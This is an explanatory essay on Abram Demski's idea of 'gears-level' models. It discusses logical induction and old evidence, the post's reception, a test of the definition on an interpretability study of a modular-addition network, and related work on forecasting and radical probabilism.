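The trader doesn't have to be able to run the process. Solomonoff induction can't be a trader, because no program can carry it out, but its probabilities are well defined. Demski suggests that a trader could specialize in betting that these probabilities will look good in hindsight. If that trader made money, the market would shift towards predictions that Solomonoff induction would later support.

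Demski also applies the idea to proofs. A logical inductor starts with no built-in notion of what a proof is or how proofs relate to theorems. A trader could bet that every theorem that appears in the market will turn out to have a proof, and would win every time. The trader could then use its winnings to bet on a statement as soon as it was shown to be provable, raising the statement's price even if the rule "provable statements turn up as theorems" had never yet made a successful prediction in advance.

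Demski therefore thinks that old evidence doesn't make logical inductors miss winning bets. The difficulty is that people can't easily see how the inductors avoid this. The theory of logical induction partly supports him. If some method's theories were reliably better than the market's prices, a trader that could recognize them in polynomial time would make unlimited profits by backing them, and a logical inductor allows no such trader. Prices must therefore eventually reflect the method's value, but this guarantee, like the others in logical induction, doesn't specify how long that will take.

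### Do gears have an advantage?

Demski concludes from Eisenstat's idea that the market favours anything with an "explicit justification". By this he means something that a trader can name ahead of time and check later, and that determines predictions of a kind that tends to be true. He infers that gears-like reasoning has an advantage over other reasoning because it can gain credibility from old evidence, and he expects this to push gears-like models above their competitors in many cases.

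The Great Master is a problem for this step. Someone can also specify "whatever the Great Master announces on day 100" as a source of predictions in advance, and anyone can check the announcement when it comes. A trader could bet that the Master's next book of Doctrines will fit all the facts known so far, win, and use the winnings to bet on the book's new claims. Followers with no gears can get credit from old evidence in just the way Demski describes, because nobody in this market needs to see how the Master arrived at anything.

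The method excludes the friend who claims to have seen everything coming, because the friend's stories depend on what has just happened and nobody can bet on them beforehand. It favors sources that people can specify in advance, whether or not they understand them. This requirement is close to determinism, Demski's first level of gears, since it stops anyone from adjusting the predictions later. It has little to do with his second level, the ability to derive the model itself.

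Gears might still help in practice. Other people can describe, repeat and improve a method of searching for short equations, while a bet on the Master is worthless once the Master dies. But this argument is about convenience for people, and it doesn't follow from the rules of the market.

Demski partly concedes the point. He writes that the push towards explicit justification isn't exactly a push towards gears as he defines them, though it "seems close". He adds that logical inductors don't seem to give gears special weight, and that the best strategy combines gears-like reasoning with other kinds. He calls all this "terribly informal" but hopes it could lead to a formal theory.

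### Wealth and truth

Ngo takes up this unfinished work in his 2026 post. He had earlier criticized logical induction for focusing on the probabilities of statements, when science mostly tries to build approximately true models. In the post he reverses this judgement. He now sees traders as something like scientific theories and their wealth as something like degrees of truth, and he asks what else logical induction would need in order to describe science.

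Solomonoff induction treats old and new evidence alike, while logical induction gives no direct credit for old evidence. Demski wants a position between the two. He thinks scientists give much more weight to successful advance predictions but still count known facts as support for a theory.

He has not worked out how to build this into the market. A Bayesian who finds a new hypothesis can go back and calculate how it would have done. In a market, the newcomer's bets would have changed past prices, and those prices would have changed everyone else's bets, so it seems the whole history would have to run again. The other traders would also need a way to know that a competitor came "from the future" and had seen the results. Ngo compares this to financial markets, where dealers protect themselves against better-informed customers by selling at higher prices than they buy at.

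Ngo also suggests letting new theories inherit credit. Scientists who find one mistake in a good theory usually repair it, and the repaired version keeps most of the original's reputation. Traders might do the same by giving money to or investing in one another. This would resemble Eisenstat's benefactor, except that the money would come from an earlier theory instead of a bet on a method. Ngo isn't sure whether such additions are important or whether it was right to leave them out of the original theory.

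He also doubts that a hypothesis's wealth can represent its degree of truth. If a mostly true theory's money is split among a hundred slightly different versions, each version is still mostly true but has only a hundredth of the wealth. Traders also make the most money by betting against the consensus, so a contrarian could grow richer than a conformist whose views were more accurate overall. Grouping similar traders together only moves the problem up to the groups. Ngo tentatively suggests treating a model's degree of truth as how far we should rely on it to guide our actions, rather than on habits and traditions that have worked for reasons nobody knows.

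A commenter under Ngo's post raised a more technical objection about the budgets that Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives to traders. The budgets have to add up to a finite total, but otherwise the designer can hand them out in almost any order and still get a logical inductor. The commenter concluded that a trader's wealth means little in this theory. Poor traders don't drop out either, because the algorithm keeps running every trader on its list, however badly that trader has done. The commenter preferred a different design, called a bounded rational inductive agent, in which hypotheses compete in an auction and those that run out of money stop taking part.

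Arbitrary starting budgets alone don't rule out reading profits as credit. A Bayesian's prior probabilities are also a choice, and the evidence shows up in how they change. But the objection does weaken comparisons of traders by their wealth. In the invented market above, the trader that backed the search method could buy fifty times as many shares as the newcomer. Part of that difference came from a successful bet, and the rest came from their arbitrary starting budgets of $10 and $1.

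## How readers judged the post and what it offers researchers

Although Demski left most of this theory informal, LessWrong's readers rated the post among the best of 2018. The moderators curated it, selecting it for a wider audience. At the end of 2019, users voted on posts from 2018 in the site's first annual review. Demski's post came sixth out of 75, and fourth among the 20 posts about AI, according to *2018 Review*, the organisers' account of the results.

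Only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, and most posts received between 10 and 20 votes. The organisers estimated that two or three people casting moderately strong votes could have moved a post about ten places. They trusted the overall ranking to within about ten places, and thought the posts at the very top were very unlikely to have ended up far from where they did. They also admitted two mistakes. For the first half of the voting period, the page listed the posts with the fewest nominations first instead of in random order, and 15 to 30% more people voted on the posts that appeared early. The software also deducted too few points for negative votes, though correcting this moved only a few posts, by one to three places.

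These errors hardly affect the conclusion that the voters liked the post. But only about one in seven eligible users voted, and a vote among forum members is weak evidence that Demski is right.

The LessWrong team then published a printed collection, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, with 41 of the top-voted essays from more than 2,000 posts. Ben Pace's *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* (2020) lists Demski's post as the last essay in the volume on epistemology.

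### Praise, and a dispute over names

Readers mostly praised the post for explaining logical induction. One wrote that it finally made them understand how the theory works. It also led them, together with another of Demski's posts, to give up Bayesianism as the foundation of epistemology "in embedded contexts", where reasoners are part of the world they reason about. Another reader said the post took them from "utter-darkness" to a "heavy-fog" understanding. They still couldn't see how logical induction relates to updating on evidence, but thought a theory needs explanations at every level from intuition to formal proof.

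The reader who suggested "gears" and "meta-gears" considered determinism and reconstructability great concepts with terrible names. Demski admitted that he hadn't put much effort into the names and suggested "gears inside" and "gears outside" instead. The reader replied that Demski's new clarity might justify changing what "gears" covers. Under the reader's proposal, the Great Master's Doctrines have gears and lack only meta-gears, whereas for Demski a model that nobody can derive lacks half of what "gears" means.

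In *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory*, the computer scientist William Gasarch (2022) called Demski's essay the most technical in the book, complained that it had no examples, and said he felt like shouting "Does it Work? Can you test it?" The complaint about examples is a little unfair, since the essay contains several thought experiments. But Demski never uses his definition to judge a real scientific explanation.

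### Trying the definition on a real case

A researcher can ask three questions about an explanation: whether other people could work out what it predicts, whether they could derive the explanation itself from known principles, and whether anyone, before checking the facts, named the method that produced it.

A small neural network makes a good test case. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one to add whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. A clock does the same with 12: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. They found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles around a circle. To add the numbers *a* and *b*, it gives each possible answer *c* a score made up of waves of the form

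cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where *k* is a whole number. Each wave reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. A single wave isn't enough, because some wrong answer always scores above 0.998. The network therefore adds up waves for several values of *k*, and a wrong answer that does well on one wave does badly on others.

Anyone who knows this explanation can work out that deleting those few waves from the network's calculations should ruin its answers, while deleting the other waves should do little harm. Nanda and colleagues tried both, and the predictions held.

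Deriving the explanation itself is harder. Trigonometry shows why the method gives right answers, but not why training should find it. When the researchers trained the network again from different starting weights, it used different values of *k*. Zhong, Liu and colleagues then found, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different method of addition. Demski's ideal was to see why almost any successful network must have a certain structure, but even a perfect understanding of addition wouldn't reveal which method a particular network uses.

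Nanda and colleagues discovered the waves by examining a trained network, so that network is old evidence, and the fit with it is partly a result of the search. A team could earn credit in the way Eisenstat suggests by publishing its procedure for finding such waves and then applying it to networks that nobody has examined.

### Looking inside the box

These tests involve examining the network's internals, which are central to another definition of gears. *Gears Level* quotes John Wentworth's proposal that gears-level models make "falsifiable predictions about the internals of a system", separate from its visible behaviour. A model could predict all the behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the internals.

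Wentworth's definition handles the Doctrines more easily than Demski's does. The tables of numbers predict what happens without describing what produces it, so they have no gears, and nobody needs to decide whether they are an elegant set of axioms. But the definition is less helpful in mathematics. People can understand the proof of the prime number theorem more or less well, but there is no internal mechanism to examine.

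Knowing a system's inner workings may not be enough for understanding either. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes a computer built from falling dominoes, whose behaviour depends on whether 641 is prime. A model could track every domino and predict each fall, and anyone could check the predictions by watching. It would still not capture the reason for the overall pattern, which is that 641 is prime. A person can show this by dividing 641 by each of the nine primes from 2 to 23, because if 641 were not prime, at least one of them would divide it evenly. Demski's distinction between following a proof and seeing why it holds fits this case well.

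Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, face the same difficulty with neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network by finding out what its internal parts do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already know every weight in a network and can calculate its output for any input, but still don't understand it. They start from Deutsch's view of explanation, as Demski did in part, and develop it separately for this field.

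They require four things of an explanation in mechanistic interpretability:

- It is model-level, so it concerns the network itself and not the larger system around it.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things really present in the network and doesn't merely offer a helpful story.
- It is causal-mechanistic, so it traces how one step produces the next.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

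Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can believe only for outside reasons such as the oracle's record. The Great Master's followers are in this position. To rule out explanations that only match a network's outputs, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define "explanatory faithfulness" as how closely an explanation's intermediate values match those at each layer of the network. Suppose someone says the network for adding numbers looks up each sum in a table. This explanation would give the right output every time, but its steps would be wrong.

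Their paper also bears on Demski's preference for simple theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that understanding is closely related to compression, because a good explanation uses regularities to describe many observations briefly. But they note that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. If so, making the Doctrines shorter wouldn't necessarily help the followers. An explanation also has to be in a form that people can grasp, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability has to assume that such a form exists. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It is the conjecture that humans can understand the methods networks learn that work on new cases. They acknowledge that networks sometimes memorize answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

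### Deconfusion

Demski's definition can help people avoid misunderstanding one another, even without a formula for gears. MIRI calls this kind of work "deconfusion". In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described it as making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

Soares gave the example of infinity. As a child he wondered how infinity plus 8 could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which would seem to show that 8 equals 0. Mathematicians removed the confusion by defining two collections as the same size when their members can be paired off exactly. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on pair off with 9, 10, 11 and so on, so adding 1 through 8 to the front of the second collection doesn't change its size. Subtracting infinity has no meaning under this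 definition, so the argument that 8 equals 0 fails.

Soares published this nine months after Demski's post, which doesn't use the word but is a partial example of what Soares describes. Demski separates three things people might mean when they say that a follower of the Great Master has a good model. They might mean that the predictions come true, that anyone can calculate them, or that someone can explain where they come from. Before the post, people could argue about whether the follower had a good model without noticing that they meant different things.

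Demski's definition leaves more room for disagreement than the mathematicians' definition of size for infinite collections, which lets strangers agree about which collections are equally large. People who learn Demski's definition may still disagree about whether someone really "sees the derivation", or about what to count as an axiom, although they will at least know what they disagree about.

### The case against relying on gears alone

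Demski did not intend gears-level reasoning to replace other ways of reasoning. In *Gears Level & Policy Level*, he proposed "gears level" and "policy level" as alternatives to "inside view" and "outside view". He published that post in November 2017, after he had written most of the longer 2018 post. Policy-level reasoning means judging a way of making decisions by how well it works across many cases.

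Suppose a researcher lists every step of a project and estimates that it will take 12 weeks. Her last five projects all took about twice as long as she had planned. At the policy level, she should expect this one to take about 24 weeks, even if she can't find a mistake in the list. The list is still useful because, unlike her record, it shows which steps she could drop to finish sooner.

Research on forecasting gives a stronger reason for caution. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over almost two decades. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom he called "foxes", were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term predictions in their own fields, where they knew the most and could find the most support for their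 theory.

Detail can mislead people in a similar way, because each added step can make a prediction feel more convincing while lowering the chance that all of it is right. If a prediction depends on ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

Tetlock's results count most clearly against relying on a single model. A hedgehog's big idea is often flexible enough to fit whatever happens, in which case it fails Demski's test of determinism and isn't a gears-level model. But a model can pass that test and still leave out something important. The person using it may not find out until a prediction fails, and often the only warning is a record of past errors.

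Gears-level models also take time to build. Wentworth's *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019) compares them to expensive equipment, which costs a lot at first and pays for itself over a long period. Suppose technicians can adjust a new machine by trial and error in two days. Working out how the machines function would take 30 days, after which each adjustment would take a quarter of a day. Trial and error takes less total time for up to 17 machines, and understanding them first takes less for 18 or more. Understanding is even more valuable if the design is likely to change, because technicians who understand the mechanism may be able to adapt, while the others would have to start again.

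### Bayesianism after the post

Demski returned to the other half of his project, correcting Bayesian theory, in *Radical Probabilism* (2020). He wrote that the earlier post was one of his most appreciated, but that he didn't have the impression it had changed many people's thinking. If its project had succeeded, he would have expected new, practical probabilistic reasoning tools that openly break Bayes' law, most of which he couldn't yet offer.

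The title refers to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who rejected the idea that learning always means becoming certain of some observation. Someone who glimpses a piece of cloth by candlelight may come away thinking that it is probably green, without being able to state any fact that they now know for certain. Jeffrey's rule handles this by changing the probability of "green" directly and letting other beliefs follow. If E is the statement that the cloth is green and H is some other statement, the new probability of H is

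P′(H) = P(H|E) × P′(E) + P(H|not E) × P′(not E).

Suppose green cloth has an 80% chance of selling tomorrow and other cloth has a 30% chance. If the glimpse raises the probability that the cloth is green from 30% to 70%, the chance of a sale rises from 45% to 65%.

Radical probabilism goes further and allows beliefs to change through thought alone, as they do in a logical inductor. It still rules out changes the reasoner could predict, so someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. The traders in a logical inductor enforce this in the long run.

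Ngo objects to Bayesianism on different grounds in *Why I'm Not a Bayesian* (2024). Bayesians attach probabilities to statements that are either true or false, but people mostly reason with models that are partly right. For example, Mercury's orbit shows that Newton's theory of gravity is false as an exact claim, so a well-informed Bayesian should give it a probability near zero, but engineers still use it to plan spacecraft trajectories. Ngo later tried to get around this problem with the proposal about traders' wealth.

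A model can meet Demski's two-level definition of gears without being exactly true. Students can derive planetary orbits from Newton's laws, and they can also learn how the laws fit with simpler facts about motion. Newton's model therefore counts as gears-level even though it is slightly wrong in places, but the definition doesn't help us decide how far to trust it.
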